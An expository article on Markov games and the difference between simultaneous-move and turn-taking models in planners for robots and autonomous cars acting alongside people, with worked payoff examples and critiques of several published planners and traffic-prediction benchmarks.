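# Markov games and turn-taking models for people and robots that act at the same time

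## Acting at the same time: the problem and the basic terms

Markov games, called stochastic games in the older mathematical literature, are models of several decision makers who act repeatedly in a situation that their own actions change. Roboticists use them to plan the movements of machines that share a space with people. Such a model may be needed when, for example, a guide robot crosses a museum hall and a visitor's path cuts across the robot's. They will reach the crossing point at about the same time, and each can either go ahead or yield. If one goes and the other yields, the one who yields is briefly delayed. If both yield, they stand facing each other and lose more time. If both go, they collide. Either could choose easily after seeing what the other does, but they must choose at the same time.

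Many planning programs still compute the robot's move as if the person or the robot had this knowledge. Explaining whether that matters, and what to use instead, requires a few terms from planning and game theory.

### One decision maker: the Markov decision process

The usual formalism for robot planning has a single *agent*, which can be any decision maker, human or machine. A *state* describes the situation in enough detail to predict what may happen next, and might include the robot's position and speed. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. A *reward* is a number that measures how good the immediate result is. A delay, for example, has a negative reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives either an action or a probability for each available action in every state. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards, the probabilities of moving from one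 state to the next, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards. Under the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

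The sum runs over the possible next states s′, T is the probability of reaching s′ from s with action a, and R is the reward for that transition. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through an example with a corridor of three cells, where each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, and γ is 0.9. For the middle cell, the equation is V = 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.9 · V, which gives V = 0.8/0.82, or about 0.98. The left-hand cell has a value of about 0.86, and the best policy is to walk right everywhere.

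Nothing in that corridor has plans of its own, and the floor is equally slippery on every step, whatever the agent did earlier. An MDP can represent other agents, including people, only as it represents the floor, as part of the environment with fixed behaviour. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994), which brought Shapley's 1953 stochastic games into machine learning, called this view "solipsistic".

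An MDP can include an automatic door, or a visitor who slows down whenever the robot comes within two metres, as long as the rules they follow stay the same. The textbook chapter *Sequential Problems* (2022) explains how to reduce a problem with several agents to an ordinary MDP for one of them, by holding the other agents' policies fixed and averaging the transition probabilities and rewards over what those policies would do. Garrido-Merchán notes that this reduction is exact while the others' behaviour stays the same over time, but fails when they are learning as well.

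Many robot planners ignore how people will move. *Robust Motion Planning and Safety Benchmarking in Human Workspaces* (Lo, Alkoby and Stone, 2019) describes the problems this causes. The planner looks for the best path through the space that is free of obstacles now, but that path may no longer work when people move. A robot that keeps replanning moves erratically, and people nearby find its path hard to predict. If it instead plans far ahead as though people will stay where they are, it becomes overcautious and may treat a stream of pedestrians as impassable, even though a gap would open as it approached. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) reports the same problem in autonomous cars, which may never merge onto a highway if they treat people as obstacles to plan around. Drivers brake for a merging car, but a planner that ignores this waits for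 an existing gap instead of expecting drivers to make one.

### Periods, and what each agent can see

A model with a second decision maker has to divide time into steps, called *periods*. At the start of each period, every agent selects an action. *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces*, a 2021 revision of the earlier work by Lo, Fernandez and colleagues, specifies that each agent carries out its action continuously until the period ends. In the 2019 planner, a period lasted one second. The *joint action* is the list of what all agents do in the same period, for example (robot goes, visitor yields), and as a whole it determines the probabilities of the next state. An agent's *current action* is the one it is choosing in the present period, which the other agents learn only at the start of the next period.

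*Simultaneous-move models* and *turn-taking models* differ in whether one agent knows the other's current action when it chooses its own. Let h be the history that both agents have observed. In a simultaneous-move model, the robot and the human each choose an action based only on h, so neither choice can depend on the other. In a turn-taking model, one of them, say the human, chooses based on both h and the robot's current action.

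Seeing the robot's move first changes what a strategy is for the visitor. With the past given, a visitor in the simultaneous model has two pure strategies, to go or to yield. In the turn-taking model, a strategy must name a reply to each of the robot's two actions, so the visitor has four: always go, always yield, do the same as the robot, or do the opposite. Doing the opposite always avoids both the collision and the standoff, but a real visitor can follow this strategy only after seeing the robot's move.

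In some turn-taking models, the state determines who may act. The planner in *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025) divides states into those where only the robot may act and those where only the human may act, and the two kinds strictly alternate.

Whether moves are "simultaneous" depends more on what each agent knows than on exact timing. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) defines simultaneous moves in traffic as those where drivers select their actions within the same decision stage and do not observe each other's current actions. By this definition, a visitor who sets off a tenth of a second after the robot, too soon to have seen it start and reacted, is still choosing simultaneously.

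### The crossing as a table of payoffs

Game theory represents a single period of such an encounter as a table. The figures below are illustrative. Each cell lists the robot's reward and then the human's, measured as delay in seconds. The value −20 stands for a collision, although a collision can't really be measured in seconds.

| | Human goes | Human yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot goes** | −20, −20 | 0, −2 |
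| **Robot yields** | −2, 0 | −3, −3 |

A *best response* is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the human yields, the robot gets 0 by going and −3 by yielding, so its best response is to go. If the human goes, the robot gets −20 by going and −2 by yielding, so its best response is to yield. The same holds for the human with the roles exchanged, so each agent's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does.

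A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own. The table has two. When the robot goes and the human yields, the robot cannot improve on 0, and the human would turn a 2-second delay into a collision by going. The same holds with the roles reversed. The cell where both yield is not an equilibrium, because either agent would save 3 seconds by going, and neither is the cell where both go. The table gives no reason to prefer one equilibrium to the other, so an agent that knows the whole table, and knows that the other agent knows it, still does not know whether to go.

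The table also shows when treating the person as part of the environment works and when it fails. Suppose the robot's records show that visitors went ahead in one crossing out of ten. The robot then loses 2 seconds on average by going (a tenth of 20) and 2.9 by yielding (a tenth of 2 plus nine tenths of 3), so it should go. If half of the visitors had gone ahead, it would lose 10 seconds by going and 2.5 by yielding, so it should yield. Both answers are correct as long as the share of visitors who go ahead stays the same. But regular visitors who notice that the robot always gives way have good reason to stop giving way themselves, and the records then no longer match how visitors behave.

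The table here resembles, but is not strictly, the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. In Chicken, a driver does better when both swerve than when only he does. Here, an agent loses 3 seconds when both yield but only 2 when it yields alone, because two agents who have both stopped must still work out who moves first. Lo and colleagues model the last moment of a crossing as an asymmetric version of Chicken.

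### The claim that turn-taking models are wrong

In a 2019 AI safety workshop paper, Lo and colleagues argue against using turn-taking models in planners for video-game characters and for robots that assist people. To evaluate an action, such a planner simulates how the human will respond, and it gives the simulated human the machine's upcoming action as an input. Real humans don't know this action in advance, because they and the machine act at the same time. Lo and colleagues therefore call the turn-taking formulation "not accurate for describing real-time interaction" and propose a Markov game in which all agents act at once.

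(The name is no guarantee of this. *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (2024) defines its stochastic game as a turn-based one, and converts continuous interaction between a robot arm and a person into turns.)

The argument seems sound in saying that within a short enough period nobody sees the other's action before choosing. The conclusion "not accurate" is less secure, because it depends on how long a period is and how quickly people react, and the 2019 paper takes simultaneity from earlier work on autonomous cars without measuring it. Li and colleagues measured something close to it in nearly 12,000 interactions between vehicles from six collections of recorded traffic. They noted every marked departure from the expected speed by either vehicle during an interaction, and counted the interaction as concurrent when both vehicles changed their behaviour and all the changes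 fell within 0.4 seconds of each other. In one collection, among vehicles whose paths crossed or converged from different directions, about 44 percent of the interactions were concurrent and 49 percent sequential. In most of the rest, only one vehicle changed its behaviour.

So neither pattern is rare, at least among cars. But the sequential cases support turn-taking models less than they appear to. Li and colleagues found that the vehicle that moved second did not always respond measurably to the first, so a driver may move second without having waited to see what the other does.

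A second confusion comes from the term "turn-taking" itself, which also describes how people behave. People alternate in conversation, and *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) points out that traffic lights and stop signs make drivers take turns at a junction so that their actions cannot interfere. Turn-taking in this sense is a pattern in what people do, whereas a turn-taking model is an assumption about what an agent knows when it chooses. When the visitor stops and the robot passes first, the result looks like a turn, but both may have chosen at the same instant and happened to pick compatible moves.

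Conversation illustrates the difference. *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) notes that the gap between two human speakers can be as short as 0.2 seconds, whereas talking robots have traditionally waited for a period of silence before preparing an answer. Such a robot takes turns in both senses, because it observes that the other speaker has finished and then acts. A person who replies after 0.2 seconds has probably been preparing to speak while the other was still talking, so the orderly exchange depends on anticipation.

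In the experiment in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), a human and an artificial agent moved alternately, and each saw the result of the other's move before choosing. A turn-taking model fits that experiment exactly. Other tasks are impossible to do in turns. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* gives the example of a woman lifting a heavy vase, who must use both hands at once because lifting with one hand and then the other would not move it.

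### Joint reward and shared reward

In the 2019 paper by Lo and colleagues, each agent i in a Markov game has its own reward function, which takes as inputs the state, the agent's own action and the actions of everyone else. The paper describes this by saying that agents "contribute to the joint reward of one another". The phrase could easily be misread, because some writing on teams uses "joint reward" for a single score that robot and human share. *Sequential Problems* also uses "joint reward function" for a set of rewards, one per agent. The notation in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) follows the same usage, and the book has a separate term, "common-reward games", for games in which all agents share one reward.

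*Joint reward* here means a reward that depends on the joint action, and each agent may have a different one. *Shared reward* is the special case where all agents have the same reward function. The rewards in the crossing table are joint but not shared, because when the robot goes and the human yields, the robot gets 0 and the human gets −2. Dragan also models human-robot interaction with two reward functions, each depending on both agents' actions, and treats shared reward as the easiest simplification. If the person and the robot have the same reward function, and both know it, the planner can compute one best plan for the pair as though it also controlled the person's body.

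Sharing a reward removes the conflict of interest, but neither agent can see the other's current action. Suppose that the robot and the visitor both care only about their total delay. Either orderly passing is then worth −2 to each of them, a standoff −6 and a collision −40. Neither cares who goes first anymore, but there are still two equally good joint actions. A central planner that moved both bodies could pick either one. If the robot and the visitor choose separately, the robot may pick the one in which it goes first while the visitor picks the one in which the visitor goes first, and they collide. Garrido-Merchán identifies this as the point where treating a shared-reward game as one large MDP goes wrong for agents who decide independently, because the MDP keeps the best achievable value but loses the information about which of the best joint actions each agent will select.

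## How turn-taking models give one agent the other's current action

A program can reveal the robot's current action to a simulated person even if its programmer never decided that it should. This happens if the program first updates the simulated world for the robot's move and then applies its *human model*, the rule that predicts what a person will do in each state, to the updated world. Lo and colleagues object to this pattern in planners for video games and for collaborative robots. POMCoP, one of the planners they name, is the clearest example.

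### The chained transition

In *POMCoP* (2012), Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez present a planner for a *sidekick*, a computer-controlled character that helps a human player. The sidekick does not know the player's intention, such as which of several fugitives the player is chasing. POMCoP therefore plans in *belief space*, keeping a probability for each possible intention and looking for actions that do well given those probabilities. Sometimes the best action is to ask a question or to wait until the player's movements reveal the intention.

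To compare two actions, the planner has to predict the state after both the sidekick and the player have moved:

1. The sidekick's action a changes the state from s to s′.
2. The human model looks at s′ and chooses the player's action b.
3. That action changes the state from s′ to s″.

The planner then chains the two changes into a single transition that starts in s, ends in s″ and mentions only the sidekick's action. If θ stands for the player's intention and π for the human model, the transition is

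T(s″ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · π(b | s′, θ) · P(s″ | s′, b)

where the sum runs over all intermediate states s′ and all player actions b.

The player learns the sidekick's move in the middle factor, because π takes as input s′, the state of the world after that move. If moves always succeed and each leads to a different state, the player can infer the exact action from s′. If moves sometimes fail, as in the slippery corridor, the simulated player also knows whether this one failed, which the sidekick could not know when it chose.

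At the museum crossing, s is the state in which the robot and the visitor are each one step away. If the robot goes, s′ contains a robot in the middle of the crossing, and a sensible human model predicts that the visitor will yield, say with probability 0.95. If the robot yields, s′ contains a robot at rest, and the model predicts with the same probability that the visitor will go. In effect, the planner has given the visitor the strategy of doing the opposite of what the robot does on the current step, which is possible only in a turn-taking model.

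A simultaneous-move planner applies the human model to s instead:

T(s″ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s, θ) · P(s″ | s, a, b)

This gives one probability that the visitor goes, whichever action the robot is considering. The chained version instead uses 0.05 when the robot considers going and 0.95 when it considers yielding. The human model may be quite accurate, since people do stop for a robot that is already in their way, but the chained version wrongly applies it to a state that the visitor has not seen yet.

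Chaining is convenient because the programmer can write one rule for how the robot's moves change the world and another for the human's. A simultaneous model needs an outcome for every joint action. If each agent can move in four directions, there are sixteen joint actions, and the programmer has to decide what happens in awkward cases, such as when both agents enter the same cell.

Chaining was correct in Cops and Robbers, the pursuit game on which Macindoe and colleagues tested POMCoP. The game is turn-based, as Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues note in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, so the player sees the sidekick's move first and s′ is a real position in the game. The dispute is about applying the same construction to people and robots who move in real time, where Lo and colleagues object that it treats people "as if they are omniscient".

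### What the human policy may depend on

A planner can compute the robot's move before the human's when the person sees the robot's action before choosing their own. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) describes such a case in a model of trust between people and robots. A person and a robot work as a team for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, both observe the state s. The robot selects an action a, and the person sees it and then selects an action b = f(s, a), where f is the person's policy. The two actions together determine the probabilities of the next state and both agents' rewards.

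The state s can include the person's trust in the robot, which the model describes with two running totals, one for good experiences with the robot and one for bad. Expected trust is the good total divided by the sum of both. If both totals are 2, expected trust is 0.5, and a successful round that adds 1 to the good total raises it to 0.6. The robot's past performance therefore influences the person through s, while its current action is a separate input.

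Guo and colleagues point out that simultaneous action is a special case of their model in which f does not depend on its second input, so f(s, a) = f′(s) for some rule f′. A program may still compute the robot's move before the human's, but the order does not matter, because the human's move would be the same whatever the robot did in that round.

The chained transition fits the same notation. If the robot's action a in state s always leads to s′, then f(s, a) is the action the human model prescribes in s′. The inputs of a planner's human policy therefore show what the planner assumes. Neither the order of the lines in the program nor the model's label is enough to determine this. Guo and colleagues, for example, call their model a two-player Markov game, although the person in it sees the robot's action before choosing.

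### Two planners criticised on the same ground

Lo and colleagues cite two other planners alongside POMCoP for giving people this knowledge. The inputs of their human policies tell a different story.

The first is the work of Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2011), who present in *CAPIR* a planner for a game called Collaborative Ghostbuster. The human player shoots ghosts in a maze, and a computer-controlled dog rounds them up. The planner treats the catching of each ghost as a separate subtask w and computes a value Q for every pair of moves by player and dog, meaning the total reward to expect after that pair. It then predicts the player's move b by

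P(b | w, s) ∝ exp( maxₐ Q(s, b, a) )

where a is the dog's move and ∝ means "proportional to". Better moves are more likely, but the player sometimes makes a poor one. The maximum over a removes the dog's actual move from the formula, so the prediction depends only on the state and the subtask. There is no intermediate state and no chaining.

The formula does assume that the player counts on the dog to make the best matching move. For example, a ghost might be in a corridor with two exits. The outcome is worth 10 if the player and the dog block different exits, and 4 if both run to the same one. Each of the player's moves then has a best case of 10, so CAPIR predicts each with probability one half, whatever the dog is doing at that moment. A player who could see the dog running right would go left almost every time, so CAPIR is modeling a player who does not see the dog's current action.

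The dog uses the player's move only after observing it, to revise its estimate of which ghost the player is after. Twenty graduate students played each of five levels twice, once with the planner controlling the dog and once with an expert from the research team controlling it, without knowing which was which. On the first three levels, the students rated the planner's dog as good as the expert's or better more than half the time. On the fourth, it remained fairly competitive but was slower than the expert to work out which ghost the player wanted. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the map, where the player could seem to be heading for any of three ghosts. Seeing the player's current action would only slightly reduce this uncertainty about the player's goal.

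The second planner comes from Nikolaidis and colleagues, who study a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. In each period, both choose a direction to rotate the table, which turns only if they choose the same one. Their human model assumes that people decide based on the last few periods, three in the main experiment. With some probability, called the person's *adaptability*, the person switches to the strategy that the robot has recently been following, and otherwise keeps to his or her own. The inputs to this policy are the state and a history that ends with the previous period, so they don't include the robot's current action.

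In the experiment, as in the model, participants chose without seeing the robot's current action. They worked online with a simulated robot, clicking a button to choose a direction, and then either saw the table turn or read a message that the robot had tried to turn it the other way. In a pilot study with 30 people, where the model looked back only one period, the person and the robot sometimes gave in during the same period, each adopting the other's direction, so they disagreed again. This happened in 23 percent of the samples. Nikolaidis and colleagues compare it to two pedestrians on a narrow street who keep stepping to the same side. The problem requires simultaneous choices, because if either the person or the robot had seen the other switch first, that one would have kept its direction.

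The main experiment also shows that a robot can influence people even if we don't assume that they see its current action. The researchers kept only participants who at first preferred the worse of two ways to turn the table. Of those who worked with the new planner, 57 percent adopted the robot's better way, compared with 26 percent of those whose robot had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. These people were responding to the robot's actions in earlier periods.

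Judging by the published equations, POMCoP is the only model Lo and colleagues criticize that their criticism fits, and its own game was turn-based. The criticism is still a fair warning for anyone who reuses the chained transition for a robot in a corridor, where people and robots move at the same time. It also applies, in a stronger form than they give it, to a planner they cite for support.

### Cars that plan around a driver's best response

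That planner controls an autonomous car among human drivers. It goes back to *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverages Effects on Human Actions*, a 2016 paper by Sadigh, Sastry, Seshia and Dragan, and Dragan sets out its logic in her overview. It is a *leader-follower* or *Stackelberg* model, in which one agent commits first and the other chooses a best response to that commitment. Let u be the car's sequence of controls (steering and acceleration) over the next several time steps, and v the driver's. The planner solves one optimisation inside another:

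v*(u) = argmaxᵥ R_human(s, u, v)

u* = argmaxᵤ R_robot(s, u, v*(u))

The first line finds the driver's best response to any plan the car might adopt. The second uses those responses to find the car's best plan. The car carries out only the first control in u*, observes what happens, and solves both problems again. The car obtains the driver's reward function in advance by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers what people want from recordings of what they do.

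The simulated driver in this model knows more than POMCoP's simulated player. The player sees one move by the sidekick, whereas the driver responds to all of u, including controls that the car has not yet applied and may change when it replans.

Dragan gives three reasons for not solving the full game between car and driver. First, computing a solution is intractable. Second, when the two reward functions differ, the game has many equilibria, and computing them all would not reveal which one the driver was following. Third, people do not seem to make everyday decisions by solving games. Computing the best response of a driver who treats the car's behaviour as fixed is much easier.

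The crossing table shows how the leader-follower assumption deals with the second difficulty. Suppose the robot leads. If it goes, the visitor yields and the robot gets 0. If it yields, the visitor goes and the robot gets −2. The robot therefore goes, which leads to the equilibrium that favours the leader, one of two in the table. But nothing in the table makes the robot the leader, and a visitor who reasoned the same way would also go.

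A car with this planner sometimes merges in front of another vehicle because it expects the other driver to slow down. At an intersection where its reward is higher if the other driver goes first, it begins to back up, which makes it safer for that driver to go. Dragan and her collaborators tested the planner with people in a driving simulator. The car appeared to earn significantly more reward than it did with a planner that treated the person as an obstacle.

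This is good evidence that a car should expect drivers to react to it, but weaker evidence for the leader-follower model in particular, because the comparison was with a planner that expected no reaction. A planner that expected drivers to react one period later, to what they had just seen, might have done as well.

Some of the benefit may also come from replanning. In another study that Dragan describes, 234 people worked with a robot avatar on route-planning puzzles in which the two had to visit a set of targets quickly. One version of the robot kept to its original joint plan. Another recomputed the plan each time the person reached a target, which required knowing only what the person had already done. Teams finished significantly faster with the second version.

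Lo and colleagues cite the 2016 driving paper for the claim that people and robots act simultaneously, although that paper's planner makes the leader-follower assumption they reject. The citation is defensible, since one can believe that two cars move at the same moment and still use a leader-follower model because the accurate one is too hard to solve. How well the model approximates driving depends on how much of the car's plan its visible motion reveals, and how quickly.

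For some tasks, the same nested optimisation is not an approximation. Dragan also describes a robot that hands objects to people. A person tends to grasp a mug in whatever way is comfortable at that moment, even if it means twisting an arm later to put the mug on a shelf. The robot therefore predicts how the person would grasp the mug for each way of holding it out, and chooses a way that makes the comfortable grasp also suitable for placing the mug on the shelf. The robot can hold the mug still while the person looks at it and reaches, so the person sees the relevant part of the robot's action before grasping it.

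### When the robot sees the person's input

The robot can also be the agent that chooses second. This is normal in *shared autonomy*, which *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) defines as combining a user's input with a robot's own decisions to control the robot. When the user of a robotic wheelchair pushes a joystick, the controller reads the joystick's position before it sends a command to the motors. A robot arm works the same way when a person steers it by hand control while software corrects the path.

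A model of such a system should let the robot's policy depend on the person's current action. If b is the user's input and Q(s, a, b) the value of combining it with robot action a, the controller can expect

E[ maxₐ Q(s, a, b) ]

where E is the average over the inputs the user might give. A robot that had to choose without seeing the input could expect only maxₐ E[ Q(s, a, b) ], which is never higher and often lower. Take a wheelchair in front of two doorways whose user wants each of them half the time, and count 1 for lining up with the right doorway and 0 for the wrong one. A controller that reads the joystick scores 1 every time, and one that has to commit beforehand averages 0.5.

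The advantage is real because the controller receives the joystick signal before it issues the motor command. It disappears when the same person gets out of the wheelchair and walks across the robot's path. The person then steps while the robot is moving, and the controller gets no signal beforehand. A planner that still used the first formula here would be overconfident in the same way as the chained model, with the roles reversed.

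In shared control, too, only the robot knows the other agent's current action. Users push the joystick before they know how the controller will correct them, although they may have learned from earlier corrections what to expect. The 2017 paper by Nikolaidis and colleagues accounts for this learning with a bounded-memory model of how users adapt. The robot uses the model to predict the user's response as it tries to guide them towards a more effective strategy, sometimes against their own preference.

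### Tasks in which the turns are real

Guo and colleagues justify the order of moves in their trust model by the person's role as a supervisor, who observes what the robot does and can then intervene. If a robot proposes to search a building and waits for approval, the supervisor knows its current action before choosing, and f(s, a) is the right form for the human policy. The robot has to wait, because a supervisor watching a robot that is already driving can respond only to what it has done so far. By the time a correction arrives, the robot is carrying out its next action.

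Some physical tasks can be set up with turns, like a board game. In *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance*, the 2025 planner with separate robot and human states, a robotic arm and a person take turns placing or removing blocks on a three-by-three grid. The robot's task is to keep returning to positions in which at least four cells are full and no two full cells share a side. The person has a different task, such as filling a diagonal, which the robot does not know. Each agent can see the result of the other's last move before making its own. No chaining is necessary, because the model keeps the intermediate state that POMCoP's transition function sums out.

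The person and the robot can see each other's moves and still fail to make progress. If each insists on filling a different diagonal, they can undo each other's work indefinitely. The robot first tries to adapt. When it notices that the person keeps filling one diagonal, it can build on that diagonal, since a full diagonal and one more corner make four cells with no shared sides. If adapting is not enough, for example because the person keeps putting a block where it stops the robot's progress, the robot asks the person to remove a particular block.

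The 2025 paper also tests its planner in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two cooks prepare soups, with a probabilistic strategy in place of the human. The programmer can make the simulated cooks alternate, but two people in a real kitchen would act at the same time, without waiting for each other to finish.

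## What goes wrong when the current action cannot be seen

The robot's expected reward at the museum crossing depends on what it and the person each know when they choose. Let Q(s, a, b) be the robot's expected total reward if it does a while the person does b in state s, and let π(b | s) be the probability that the person does b. The state s includes everything both have observed so far. Three formulas for the value of a single period differ only in where the maximum and the average appear.

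### Three values for one period

If neither can see the other's current action, the robot has to settle on one action and average over what the person might do:

V₁(s) = maxₐ Σ π(b | s) · Q(s, a, b)

The sum runs over the person's actions b. Lo and colleagues use this formula in their Markov game, and note that the best action depends on the robot's estimate of the other agents' policies. If the person sees the robot's action, as in a leader-follower model, the person's best response goes inside the maximum:

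V₂(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a, b\*(a)), where b\*(a) is the person's best response to a

If the robot sees the person's action first, as the wheelchair controller does, the average comes last:

V₃(s) = Σ π(b | s) · maxₐ Q(s, a, b)

V₃ is never lower than V₁. If a′ is the best action under the first formula, then for every b the highest Q the robot can reach is at least Q(s, a′, b), because it could pick a′. Averaging both sides over b gives V₃ ≥ V₁. The two are equal only if a single robot action is best against everything the person might do. Otherwise the difference is the *value of perfect information*, the most expected return the robot should give up to learn the person's move before choosing its own. A planner that uses V₃ for a robot without that information overestimates the state's value by this amount.

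V₂ may be higher or lower than V₁. It is higher at the crossing, because a visitor who sees the robot go has good reason to keep clear. It is lower when a child tries to block the robot as a game. Suppose both pick left or right, and the robot gains 1 if they pick different sides and loses 1 if they pick the same side. A child who saw the robot's move would block it every time, so V₂ is −1. If the child has to guess and picks each side half the time, the robot gets 0 on average, so a planner that used V₂ would be too pessimistic.

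In the crossing table, if the visitor goes with probability p, the robot's expected value is −20p if it goes and −2p − 3(1 − p) = p − 3 if it yields. Going is better only if −20p > p − 3, which means p < 1/7.

| Chance that the visitor goes | Going yields | Yielding yields | V₂ (visitor sees robot's move) | V₃ (robot sees visitor's move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | −2 | −2.9 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 1/7 | −2.9 | −2.9 | 0 | −0.3 |
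| 1/2 | −10 | −2.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 9/10 | −18 | −2.1 | 0 | −1.8 |

A planner that assumes the visitor will see the robot's move always goes and expects to lose no time. In the first row, going is the right action, but the planner underestimates the loss by 2 seconds. In the third row, the robot loses 10 seconds on average when it could have lost 2.5. Making the simulated visitor a little unreliable doesn't fix this. With the chained model from the previous section, in which the visitor responds sensibly with probability 0.95, the planner expects −1 from going and −2.05 from yielding, so it still goes.

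The opposite assumption, that the robot will see the visitor's current move before choosing its own, causes errors earlier, when the robot chooses a route. If half of all visitors go, a planner that makes this assumption values the crossing at −1, but the best the robot can get is −2.5. Once at the crossing, the robot has to choose without seeing the move anyway, and it may well choose correctly. But if it could have taken a detour that added 2 seconds, for a value of −2, it should have done so. The planner rejected the detour because it overvalued the crossing.

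The gap between V₃ and V₁ is 18p when p is below 1/7 and 3 − 3p when p is above 1/7. It is widest, at about 2.6 seconds, when p is 1/7 and going and yielding are equally good.

### Predicting from a plan that has not happened yet

A planner that learns to predict people from recordings can make the same mistake, even without a formula that reveals the robot's action. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes the kind of query an autonomous car might send to such a predictor: "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" In *conditional behaviour prediction*, a program learns to answer such queries from recorded traffic. During training, it receives the path one car took over the next few seconds and predicts what the other cars did during that time.

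The actions in a recording may have been chosen in response to what other people had just done. Suppose that a human operator steered the museum robot while the recordings were made. In the first period, visitors slowed down half the time and sped up half the time. In the second period, the operator went if the visitor had slowed down and waited if the visitor had sped up, so the visitor had slowed down every time the robot went. A program trained on these recordings would correctly estimate that the probability of a visitor slowing down, given that the robot goes in the second period, is 1. But if the robot now commits to going whatever the visitor does, visitors will still slow down only half the time.

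Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, explain this with the distinction in causal theory between seeing and doing. The recordings show what else was true when the car took a certain path. The planner needs to know what would happen if it made the car take that path, whatever the others were doing. With r for the car's states and h for the other driver's, the probability of a recorded encounter is a product over the time steps t:

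P(h, r) = Π P(hₜ | past) · P(rₜ | past)

Conditional prediction fixes the car's path r and applies Bayes' rule. It keeps the factors P(rₜ | past), which describe how the car's driver reacted, so the car's later movements count as evidence about what the other driver did earlier. Interventional prediction replaces those factors with the planned path, so the other driver's state at each step depends only on what has happened up to that step.

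Tang and colleagues simulated two cars, each 15 metres from the point where they would collide, with the human's car moving at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5. The simulated driver follows a standard car-following model, with some random variation, and gives way if the robot's car would reach the point first at the cars' present speeds. At the start, the human's car would get there first. The robot plans to accelerate hard, at 5 metres per second squared, until it reaches 10 metres per second. If the human's car kept its speed, it would take about three quarters of a second for the robot's car to become the one due to arrive first, and until then the driver has no reason to brake.

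According to the conditional prediction, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When Tang and colleagues ran the plan in simulation 10,000 times, the human sometimes didn't yield, and otherwise began braking much later than predicted. The conditional prediction describes a driver who knew the plan in advance.

To test whether this happens with real data, they examined Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts the paths of road users, on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They divided the car's next six seconds into three parts and measured how much each part improved predictions for the first two seconds. The second and third parts come after those two seconds and should contribute nothing. They measured the contributions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a result, here the accuracy of the prediction, among the inputs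 that produced it. Depending on the measure of accuracy, the two later parts together contributed 58 to 68 percent as much as the first.

Tang and colleagues traced the leak to a channel that summarised the whole planned path before the network predicted the first step. When they blocked it, the contribution of the path's later parts fell to almost zero. Errors in distance hardly changed, but the gain in log-likelihood (a score based on the probability the network assigned to what actually happened) over a version without the car's path fell from 13.4 to 4.8 percent. A competition that ranked predictors by likelihood alone would therefore have placed the faulty network higher. They propose that benchmarks first require the contribution of later parts to be near zero, and only then compare accuracy.

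This is solid evidence of a leak, but it doesn't show how much harm the leak does on the road. The average contributions were small, and Tang and colleagues expect the bias to appear only in highly interactive situations. These are a small proportion of traffic, but they are where a planner's predictions of how others will react matter most.

Predictors that simulate everyone step by step avoid the leak if the program replaces the car's state at each step with the planned one, because later parts of the plan have not yet entered the simulation. But the planner may test manoeuvres that no recorded driver tried, and the predictions for these may be inaccurate. Tang and colleagues suggest adding a component that detects such plans.

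### Traffic simulators in which agents see each other's moves

Companies test self-driving software on simulated roads, where the other road users have to respond to the car. If a simulated driver can see the car's current move, it will avoid the car more skilfully than a real driver could, and the car will look safer than it is.

In the competition described by Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and simulate 32 ways in which the next eight seconds might go. There can be up to 128 road users, with ten time steps per second. The organisers, from the self-driving company Waymo, require every entry to have the form

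P(next positions | past) = π(car | past) · q(everyone else | past)

This is the simultaneous-move assumption, applied between the car and its surroundings. The reason given on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page is that the simulated traffic should in principle work with new versions of the car's software. The rule doesn't apply among the other road users, so a simulated cyclist may respond to a simulated pedestrian's current move.

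A second rule requires the simulation to keep observing the updated scene as it runs. One of the invalid algorithms that Montali and colleagues describe generates each road user's whole eight-second path at the start. It satisfies the first rule because road users don't see each other's current actions, but they don't react to past actions either.

The organisers checked compliance in 2023 by reading each team's report, and found that the rules were subtle. Some entries, for instance, generated many possible futures and discarded those with collisions, which are rare in real traffic. Suppose the robot and the visitor at the crossing each go half the time, independently, so that the four combinations are equally likely. If the simulator discards the one in which both go, the visitor yields in every remaining case where the robot goes. The visitor then acts as if it knew the robot's current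 action, even though its policy does not depend on that action. Montali and colleagues warn that this kind of pruning can remove collisions that the car itself caused, and make its performance look better than it is.

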